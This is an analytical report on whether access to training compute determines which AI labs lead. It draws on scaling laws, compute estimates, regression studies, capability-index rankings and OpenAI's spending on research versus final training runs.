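# Whether compute access determines which AI labs stay at the frontier

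## What training compute is and why it might decide who leads

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained through long calculations on thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in such a calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because chips improved. Few companies can pay for the largest training runs, and those companies also make most of the models that score best. This report examines whether the spending explains the scores, and so whether access to computing power decides which labs stay at the frontier, the group of models whose general capability is at or close to the best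 available at a given date.

If compute decides which labs lead, only companies with very large data centres can compete, export controls on chips hold back the countries they target, and a regulator can find every important developer by looking for large training runs. If better methods, data or staff can substitute for chips, the field stays more open to competitors and is harder to monitor. Some laws already place duties on developers whose models exceed a set threshold of training compute. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) will rise from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which could make a threshold at that level hard to administer.

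"Compute decides" can mean that it is necessary for a lab to have roughly as much compute as its rivals to stay at the frontier. A lab that kept pace for years on a tenth of its rivals' compute would refute this claim. The phrase can also mean that having enough compute is sufficient for a lab to reach the frontier and stay there, which would be false if a company secured the chips and still released second-rate models.

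Most published arguments defend the claim that labs need access to large amounts of compute to stay at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) concludes from a regression on 809 models that developers without superior access to compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that more efficient methods probably cannot make up for having ten times less compute. It also notes that the best American and Chinese models are not always the ones with the most training compute. This is evidence against the idea that compute alone is enough to lead, but it doesn't undermine the claim that labs need it.

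A lab with few chips may match the leaders once by copying a method they have just shown to work, then fall behind when they move on. A single good release is therefore weak evidence that large amounts of compute are unnecessary, and a run of them is much stronger evidence. Successful labs can also buy more chips. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sought more compute in response to fast-growing demand for its models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Compute and rank would therefore be correlated even if good models came first and the compute followed.

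### Counting the operations

For most language models two numbers give the count:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4N.

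Chinchilla, a model that Google's DeepMind lab described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation includes only the parameters used for that token.

Leading labs often keep a model's parameter count (N) and the amount of its training data (D) secret, so outsiders estimate compute from the hardware instead. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they actually reached, which is typically 30–50% in large runs. For one OpenAI image model, 2,500 chip-days at 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The error can be large. Epoch AI's most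 speculative estimates, including its figure for GPT-4, have a 90% interval that extends by a factor of 31 in either direction, which is too wide to reliably show a tenfold gap between two labs. Some estimates infer the compute a model probably needed from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI advises leaving those out of any study of how compute relates to scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

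### Why more compute gives better models

The case for compute starts from a pattern that Kaplan and colleagues measured at OpenAI. They trained language models of many sizes and recorded the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. When model size and data were well matched to the compute budget, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.050. At that rate, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times as much (2^20).

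Along this curve, each equal reduction in loss also takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. To lower its loss from 3.0 to 2.7, a lab must multiply its compute by about 8. It must then multiply that by about 10 to reach 2.4, and by a further 14 to reach 2.1.

OpenAI's own record suggests that small differences in loss can mean large differences in ability, so an 11% cut can matter even though it takes ten times the compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the losses of successive OpenAI models on a fixed set of data. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. That is a cut of 8%. The same summary says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

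The numbers in the 2020 paper are history now, and its advice on how to spend a budget did not last long. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a lab with ten times more compute make its model 5.5 times larger and its data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that both should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. Part of the disagreement came from a technical setting, the schedule for how fast a model learns. The earlier study had kept it fixed whatever the length of the run, which made training on less data look worse than it needed to be. The 2022 paper also fitted a fuller formula for the loss:

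L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. E is a floor set by the unpredictability of language, which no amount of compute removes.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam in academic and professional subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Training compute alone therefore does not determine a model's rank. But DeepMind published its method, so any rival could then apply it to a larger compute budget.

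More recent data do not fit a simple curve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times faster. If the scaling law were fixed and compute grew steadily, the decline would slow. Either OpenAI's training runs grew abruptly or its methods and data improved, and the loss curve alone is not enough to tell which.

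*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes an older and broader argument for the importance of compute than the scaling laws do. It says that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use ever more computation, especially search and learning, have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress. His reasoning depends on computation getting cheaper for everyone over decades. It explains why some methods win, but doesn't by itself show that the lab with the most chips will win.

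### Four quantities under one name

People arguing about "compute" switch between four meanings: the chips a lab owns or rents, the computation used in a released model's final training run, the computation used in the research that led to that model, and the computation used to run finished models (inference).

Chips are a stock, usually counted in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor. The AI Chip Users explorer gives these estimates for five labs at the end of 2025:

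| Lab | Computing capacity in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A table of the compute each lab owns would look very different. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google and Meta own large fleets, but their frontier labs share them with cloud customers and other parts of the business, which is why the intervals for those two labs are so wide. Epoch AI added up the shares of the five largest developers and found that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

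6ND measures the compute used in the final training run, which is also what legal thresholds usually refer to. This can be small compared with what a lab's chips can do. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation OpenAI's fleet of December 2025 could complete Chinchilla's entire training in about a quarter of an hour. Training compute can also fall while a lab's fleet grows. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled that same year.

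Research compute is used for experiments, failed runs, data generation and models that are never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

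The split between exploratory work and final training runs bears on the claim that compute is necessary. If most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer from the leader can repeat the result for a fraction of the price. Such a follower should spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

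Labs need inference compute to run their models for customers, which leaves fewer chips for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. But research also uses inference. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks, consists mostly of running the model to produce attempts. A lab with spare inference compute can also use more copies of its best model for its own research.

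The argument that a lab needs compute to stay at the frontier is mainly about its whole compute budget, year after year. But final training runs are the easiest part to estimate from public data, so they are the subject of much of the evidence.

### Effective compute

Labs also differ in how much capability they get from each operation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the lab's methods relative to a fixed reference method. Mertens and colleagues estimate that matching a late-2024 score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, would have taken 7.5 times as much compute with the methods of early 2023. If those older methods are the reference, a lab that uses 10^25 FLOP with the newer ones has an effective compute of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

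Suppose a smaller lab uses 10^25 FLOP with new methods that make each operation 7.5 times as effective, while a rival uses 10^26 FLOP with the old methods. The rival's tenfold advantage in operations shrinks to a factor of 1.3 in effective compute. Once the rival adopts the new methods, its effective compute rises to 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the gap is tenfold again. Efficiency helps the smaller lab catch up only while the larger one lacks it, which is why *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether each shortcut helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot.

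The multiplier varies with the task and the scale of training. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues find a gain of 11 times over the same period instead of 7.5. Some innovations, such as the Transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, save more compute at larger scale. These gains favour whoever already has the most chips.

### Where the frontier lies

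A lab's rank depends on the measure used. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, which lets Epoch AI compare models even after individual tests become too easy. The leading lab on this index has changed often. In Epoch AI's list of record-setters, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.1 on 18 November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 155.1 on 11 December. The uncertainty ranges of the last two overlap, so first place in a given month means little. A steadier measure is the capability lag, the time a lab takes to match a level that another lab reached first. By these figures, Google took at most three and a half months to match GPT-5.

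A single trend line for the industry's best models can also hide which lab is driving progress. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues in an ongoing comment thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI. On this reading, which is based on sparse data, Anthropic sped up similarly only in late 2025 and has since taken over as the lab that sets the pace.

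When people compared answers from GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, without knowing which was which, they preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time. Yet "mini" models often do clearly worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. A lab with modest compute will therefore look closer to the leaders in blind comparisons than on a test of rare facts.

A model can also rank at the top of an index and still fall short on realistic work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index.

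Pachocki proposes comparing developers by their models' loss, which is close to what the scaling laws predict and has no ceiling like the one that makes benchmarks obsolete. But this measure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning. This is a large omission. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149. A lab that put its extra compute into reinforcement learning would appear to make no progress on pretraining loss, even as it overtook its rivals on capability scores.

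## How closely compute tracks model rank across developers

If compute decides which labs lead, models trained with more of it should score higher, and the labs with the most should rank first. Both are roughly true across the whole field, but the link is much weaker among the leading labs.

### Separating compute from skill

The largest statistical test comes from Mertens and colleagues, who studied 809 models dating from October 2022 to March 2025. They used regression, which finds the formula that best predicts one quantity from several others, to predict a model's score on MMLU-Pro from its training compute, release date and developer. This let them estimate how much compute adds to the score when release date and developer stay the same.

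A developer's skill can be expressed as a multiple of compute. As an invented example, suppose that ten times as much compute adds 5 points to a test score, and that one developer's models score 2.5 points more than their compute and release date predict. A typical rival would then need 10^(2.5/5), or about 3.2, times as much compute to match them.

The real formula is slightly more complicated, because a score can't rise above 100%:

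ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score, corrected for random guessing, and C is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term captures methods that spread across the whole industry, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is what is specific to one model. The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 30% to 49%, or from 80% to 90%.

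Developers differ widely by this measure. Small developers would need about 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft's models, but only 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's. "Efficiency" here includes anything that raises a score without adding to the developer's own operation count, such as distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. That count leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, so some of what looks like skill may come from compute that someone else used.

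The estimates are least precise for the labs that matter most here. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is equivalent to about 10 times the compute, but the standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.2 to more than 500. The ranges for Anthropic and xAI are similarly wide. The study gives good evidence that some companies get more out of their compute than others, but it doesn't show which of the leading labs do.

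Efficiency also varies widely among a single company's models. After adjusting for release date, a major developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of each operation as those at the 10th. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, they get 186 times as much. If the 41-fold variation follows a bell curve and two labs are equally efficient on average, a lab with ten times the other's compute would produce the better model about 87% of the time, and a lab with twice the compute would do so about 63% of the time.

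This calculation probably exaggerates the role of luck for a lab's best models. Many entries in the data are variants of the same model, with 770 of them derived from only 211 base models. The dataset usually lists each variant with its base model's compute, so compute can't explain differences between variants of the same base. A chatbot and a specialised coding model built on the same base may get quite different scores, and the regression treats that gap as a difference in efficiency.

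### Where the 80–90% figure comes from

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. But compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Depending on the sample, differences between companies account for another 14–34%, and 32–47% remains unexplained.

The higher figure comes from dividing up the score of one top model at a time. Compute contributed 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model and the best in the first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last period. Log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. The regression attributes +2.9 to extra compute, +0.7 to methods shared across the industry, +0.3 to the difference between the companies and −1.3 to the individual models. Compute alone would have produced more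 than the whole improvement, but GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size and developer.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so this calculation uses an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which works out to 10^27.6 FLOP. Epoch AI considers xAI's Grok 4 the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an eighth as much. If GPT-4.5 had used the same amount as Grok 4, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2 at the same slope, which would still be most of the improvement.

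The study also includes a version of the analysis without the 16 models that relied on LifeArchitect.ai. DeepSeek-V3 is then the top model, and compute again makes the largest contribution, at +1.5. But the study puts DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a count that includes its idle parameters. Epoch AI estimates only 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a version of R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3. With that figure, compute's contribution drops to about 0.55, less than the 0.7 from shared methods. The claim that compute dominates at the frontier therefore depends heavily on the guess about GPT-4.5.

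Extra compute also helped larger models less. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into two halves by training compute, ten times as much compute tripled the odds of a correct answer in the lower half but multiplied them by only 1.6 in the upper half. A lab near the top therefore gains less from a compute advantage over its rivals than the average for the whole field suggests, and it would need more extra compute to match the benefit of a given advantage in method.

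### Compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The regression stops in March 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers newer models, including the reasoning models that the study left out. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, so the method uses models that took several tests to work out how hard each test is. If the same models score 90% on one test and 20% on another, the second is harder, and a good result on it counts for more. The expected score on a test is:

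score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

In this formula, θ is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The procedure estimates them together, so a model's estimated capability can shift a little when new results are added.

The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI ranks only models with at least four benchmark results. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as METR measures it. Google DeepMind funded the paper that describes the method, and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI controls the index.

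For compute, Epoch AI keeps a separate database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems dating back to 1950. It labels many estimates by how much confidence it has in them. Epoch AI has put the two sources side by side, and these are twelve of the newer models that have both a compute figure and a score:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
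| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 144 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148 |
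| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 141 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 145 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 144 |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 147 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146 |

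Compute only weakly predicts a model's score across developers. The correlation between the logarithm of compute and the score is about 0.3, so compute accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in scores. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored one point higher. The six models that used between 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP scored from 141 to 147.

Release dates explain part of this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute, but it came out eight months later, when better methods were available to everyone. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports a clearer upward trend in accuracy with compute on two benchmarks, where newer models also beat older ones that used the same compute.

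A narrow range of compute also weakens any correlation between compute and rank. In Mertens and colleagues' data, a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th. Without Grok 4, the largest compute figure in the table is only 16 times the smallest. Over a 16-fold range, differences in method, data and luck can easily outweigh differences in compute.

The table also lacks the most informative models. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark, all of which scored higher than every model listed above. Most of the models with figures are Chinese and open-weight (anyone can download their trained parameters). Epoch AI says some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, so their scores may overstate their ability. That would make compute look less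 important than it is.

### Ranking the labs themselves

Comparing whole labs doesn't require a compute figure for every model. The next table lists the computing capacity that five American labs were using at the end of 2025 (in millions of H100-equivalents) and their best index scores from Epoch AI at that date and at the start of August 2026.

| Lab | Capacity, December 2025 | Best score, December 2025 | Best score, early August 2026 |
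|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 154.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Meta | 1.00 | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 154.3 (Muse Spark 1.1) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 153.9 (Grok 4.5) |

At the end of 2025, five labs ranked in almost the same order by compute capacity as by model score. Only Meta and SpaceXAI swapped places. Meta had about 1.6 times SpaceXAI's capacity but scored 14 points lower. A random order of the five labs would match the compute ranking at least this well about 4% of the time.

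By August Anthropic had moved from third to first. A random order would match the December compute ranking as well as the August scores do about 12% of the time, so the match is no longer strong evidence that compute and model rank are linked. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was well within the margin of error, and less than a point separated Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. The clearest gap was between the top two and the other three. Google had used more computing capacity than Anthropic in December, yet its best score in August was 8 points lower, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Google's best score still came from a model released in February, so some of the gap may reflect when it chose to release.

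In November 2026 the two highest-ranked models again came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic had also increased its compute by then, so the December 2025 ranking no longer reliably shows which developer has the most compute.

Model rank tracks compute less closely for Chinese labs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 in August, above the best models from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the time. There are no comparable estimates of these two labs' compute, but Epoch AI believes the five American labs had the most in 2025–2026 (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). At least two labs therefore outscored three that had more compute, although the margins of error overlap and benchmark tuning may have helped the Chinese labs.

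Moonshot and Alibaba were still 5 to 6 points behind Claude Fable 5, or about five months of progress at the frontier's pace. No lab outside the five largest users of compute held first place. This fits the claim that a lab needs a great deal of compute to lead, but the scores of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI suggest that compute alone is not enough.

### Whether compute is the cause

The capacity figures are uncertain. Labs rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI infers capacity from electricity supply, spending and similar clues. It draws many plausible values for each unknown and reports the middle of the results, a process that it says involves some guesswork. The figures also include chips that serve customers, so a lab with a popular chatbot and a modest research programme could rank above one that uses nearly all its chips for research. OpenAI's split between the two uses is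 available, but the other four labs' splits are not.

Success also brings a lab more compute, because lenders and investors are more willing to fund a lab whose models sell. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest labs are planning data centres that cost far more than their profits, but takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint they hit.

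Labs can also rent compute from one another. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX has rented some of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Such deals can give more compute to whichever lab already has the best models, and Anthropic's rise is at least consistent with strong models coming before the additional compute. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and it took first place on the index in June 2026.

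Reverse causation is a smaller problem for the regression than for the ranking. The regression has a separate term for each major developer, so its estimate of compute's effect comes mostly from comparing large and small models by the same company. A company that is better at everything, and richer as a result, doesn't inflate that estimate. But each developer's term is constant over time, so if a company's methods improve over the same years in which its budget grows, the regression can attribute some of the improvement to compute.

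The data also leave out failed efforts. If a lab finishes a huge training run and then shelves the model, there is no public score, which makes large budgets look more reliable than they are. Mertens and colleagues also chose their major developers partly by performance. Most needed a model that scored above 30% on MMLU-Pro, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI qualified because they had released well-known, high-performing models. A company that spent heavily on mediocre models would therefore be less likely to be included.

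The same kind of selection can work in the other direction. Testers notice small labs mainly when those labs do something impressive, so weak models made with little compute are missing too. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

The older records still include some unsuccessful attempts. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, had 2.5 times as many parameters as Llama 2 70B but scored slightly lower on the index, 111.7 against 113.6. The institute's last entry in Epoch AI's list is a much smaller model from May 2024, so a comparison of today's leaders would leave the institute out.

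Reinforcement learning creates a different problem by making the compute figures incomplete. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while working through a question. When they included the ten models, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. The exclusion matters more for recent models. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier of the index has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning, which are the kind the regression describes.

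A count of parameters and training text leaves out the compute a lab uses for reinforcement learning, experiments and longer reasoning, so it could make compute look less important than it is. That may be one reason the labs' total capacity matched their rank at the end of 2025 better than training compute matches the scores of individual models, though five labs are too few to test the idea properly.

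## OpenAI: GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the compute spent on research

In 2025 OpenAI's final training runs shrank while its spending on research compute nearly doubled, and its models kept improving. At most other labs, training runs and total budgets grow together, which makes it hard to tell which of the two keeps a lab at the frontier.

### A smaller run and a stronger model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was a test of how much a larger pretraining run could improve a model, and it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. In a remark reproduced on the web page *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, recalled that no single cluster of chips was large enough, so the company had to spread the run over several.

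The extra compute improved GPT-4.5 roughly as much as past experience predicted. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* compares GPT-4.5 with Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text-only models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so their methods probably differed little, and the differences in their scores mostly reflect compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the score that this trend predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute.

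GPT-4.5 was still a commercial disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI also charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. The size of the difference is unclear. Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and it expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than the $500 million it estimates for xAI's Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 cost $400 million and OpenAI got as many operations per dollar as xAI did, training GPT-4.5 took about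 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or six times as much as GPT-5. The much higher LifeArchitect.ai figure for GPT-4.5 that Mertens and colleagues used would make the gap sixtyfold.

Epoch AI explains that until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, new techniques produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. With a 100-to-1 split, tripling post-training adds only 2% to total compute, while tripling pretraining adds 198%.

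Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a lab cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. The estimate is rough because it relies on limited data and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that the company lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments. A larger model needs more compute for every attempt during reinforcement learning. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore took post-training as far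 as it could on a smaller model. Lower running costs may have been another reason, but distilling a large model into a small one could also have cut those.

If this account is right, OpenAI chose a smaller training run for GPT-5 partly because it didn't have enough compute to experiment at the larger size, so GPT-5 is weak evidence that compute had stopped mattering.

The savings were also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months. At that point, tripling it would double the compute used for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

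### What OpenAI spent its compute budget on

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, according to Aigazine's summary of research by Epoch AI. The first two amounts below are also from that summary. The third comes from Epoch AI's estimate that all final runs together cost about $500 million, and the last is the remainder.

| Use of compute, 2024 | Approximate cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
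| Basic research, experiments and unreleased models | $4.5 billion | 64% |
| Final training run of GPT-4.5 | $0.4 billion | 6% |
| Final training runs of other released models | $0.1 billion | 1% |
| Running models for users | $2 billion | 29% |

This breakdown comes from Epoch AI rather than OpenAI. Epoch took the totals from press reports and estimated what each final run would have cost at cloud prices. A final run is only the run that produced the released version, and the trial runs OpenAI used to prepare for it count as research. Epoch counted models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used.

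The research total depends on an accounting assumption. The reports listed $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", which Epoch AI takes to be one year's share of a cost spread over two years. That makes $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion in all. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion, and final runs' share would fall from 10% to 7%. The estimated cost of the GPT-4.5 run is also uncertain, but even if it were twice as high, final runs would account for only 18% of the $5 billion.

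The gap probably widened in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research and training compute that year, based on projections reported by the news site The Information. At Grok 4's cost per operation, GPT-5's final training run would have cost about $66 million, or 0.7% of that sum.

The published cost of a training run is therefore a poor guide to what it takes to compete. It shows roughly what another company would pay to repeat the run if it already knew the model's design, data mix and training settings. It leaves out the cost of working those out, including failed attempts. The same applies to the training cost DeepSeek published for its V3 model.

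For a follower that can copy the leader's methods, though, the cost of the final training run may be a better estimate of what it needs to spend. OpenAI spent its $4.5 billion while trying to be first, and some of it went to ideas that never reached a product, so that figure isn't the minimum cost of a good model.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI's spending shows how much it put into research but not the results. Pachocki's 2026 post provides some evidence of the results for pretraining. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, the post's data are the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training.

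*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate this loss. The model reads the start of a text and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all tokens in the sample. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50%.

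The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed for nearly three years, except in GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. He attributes GPT-4.5's clearly lower loss to its size, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Citing Pachocki's post, overfeed.news reports that letting a model reason before it answers doesn't lower its loss, so these data don't show gains from reasoning.

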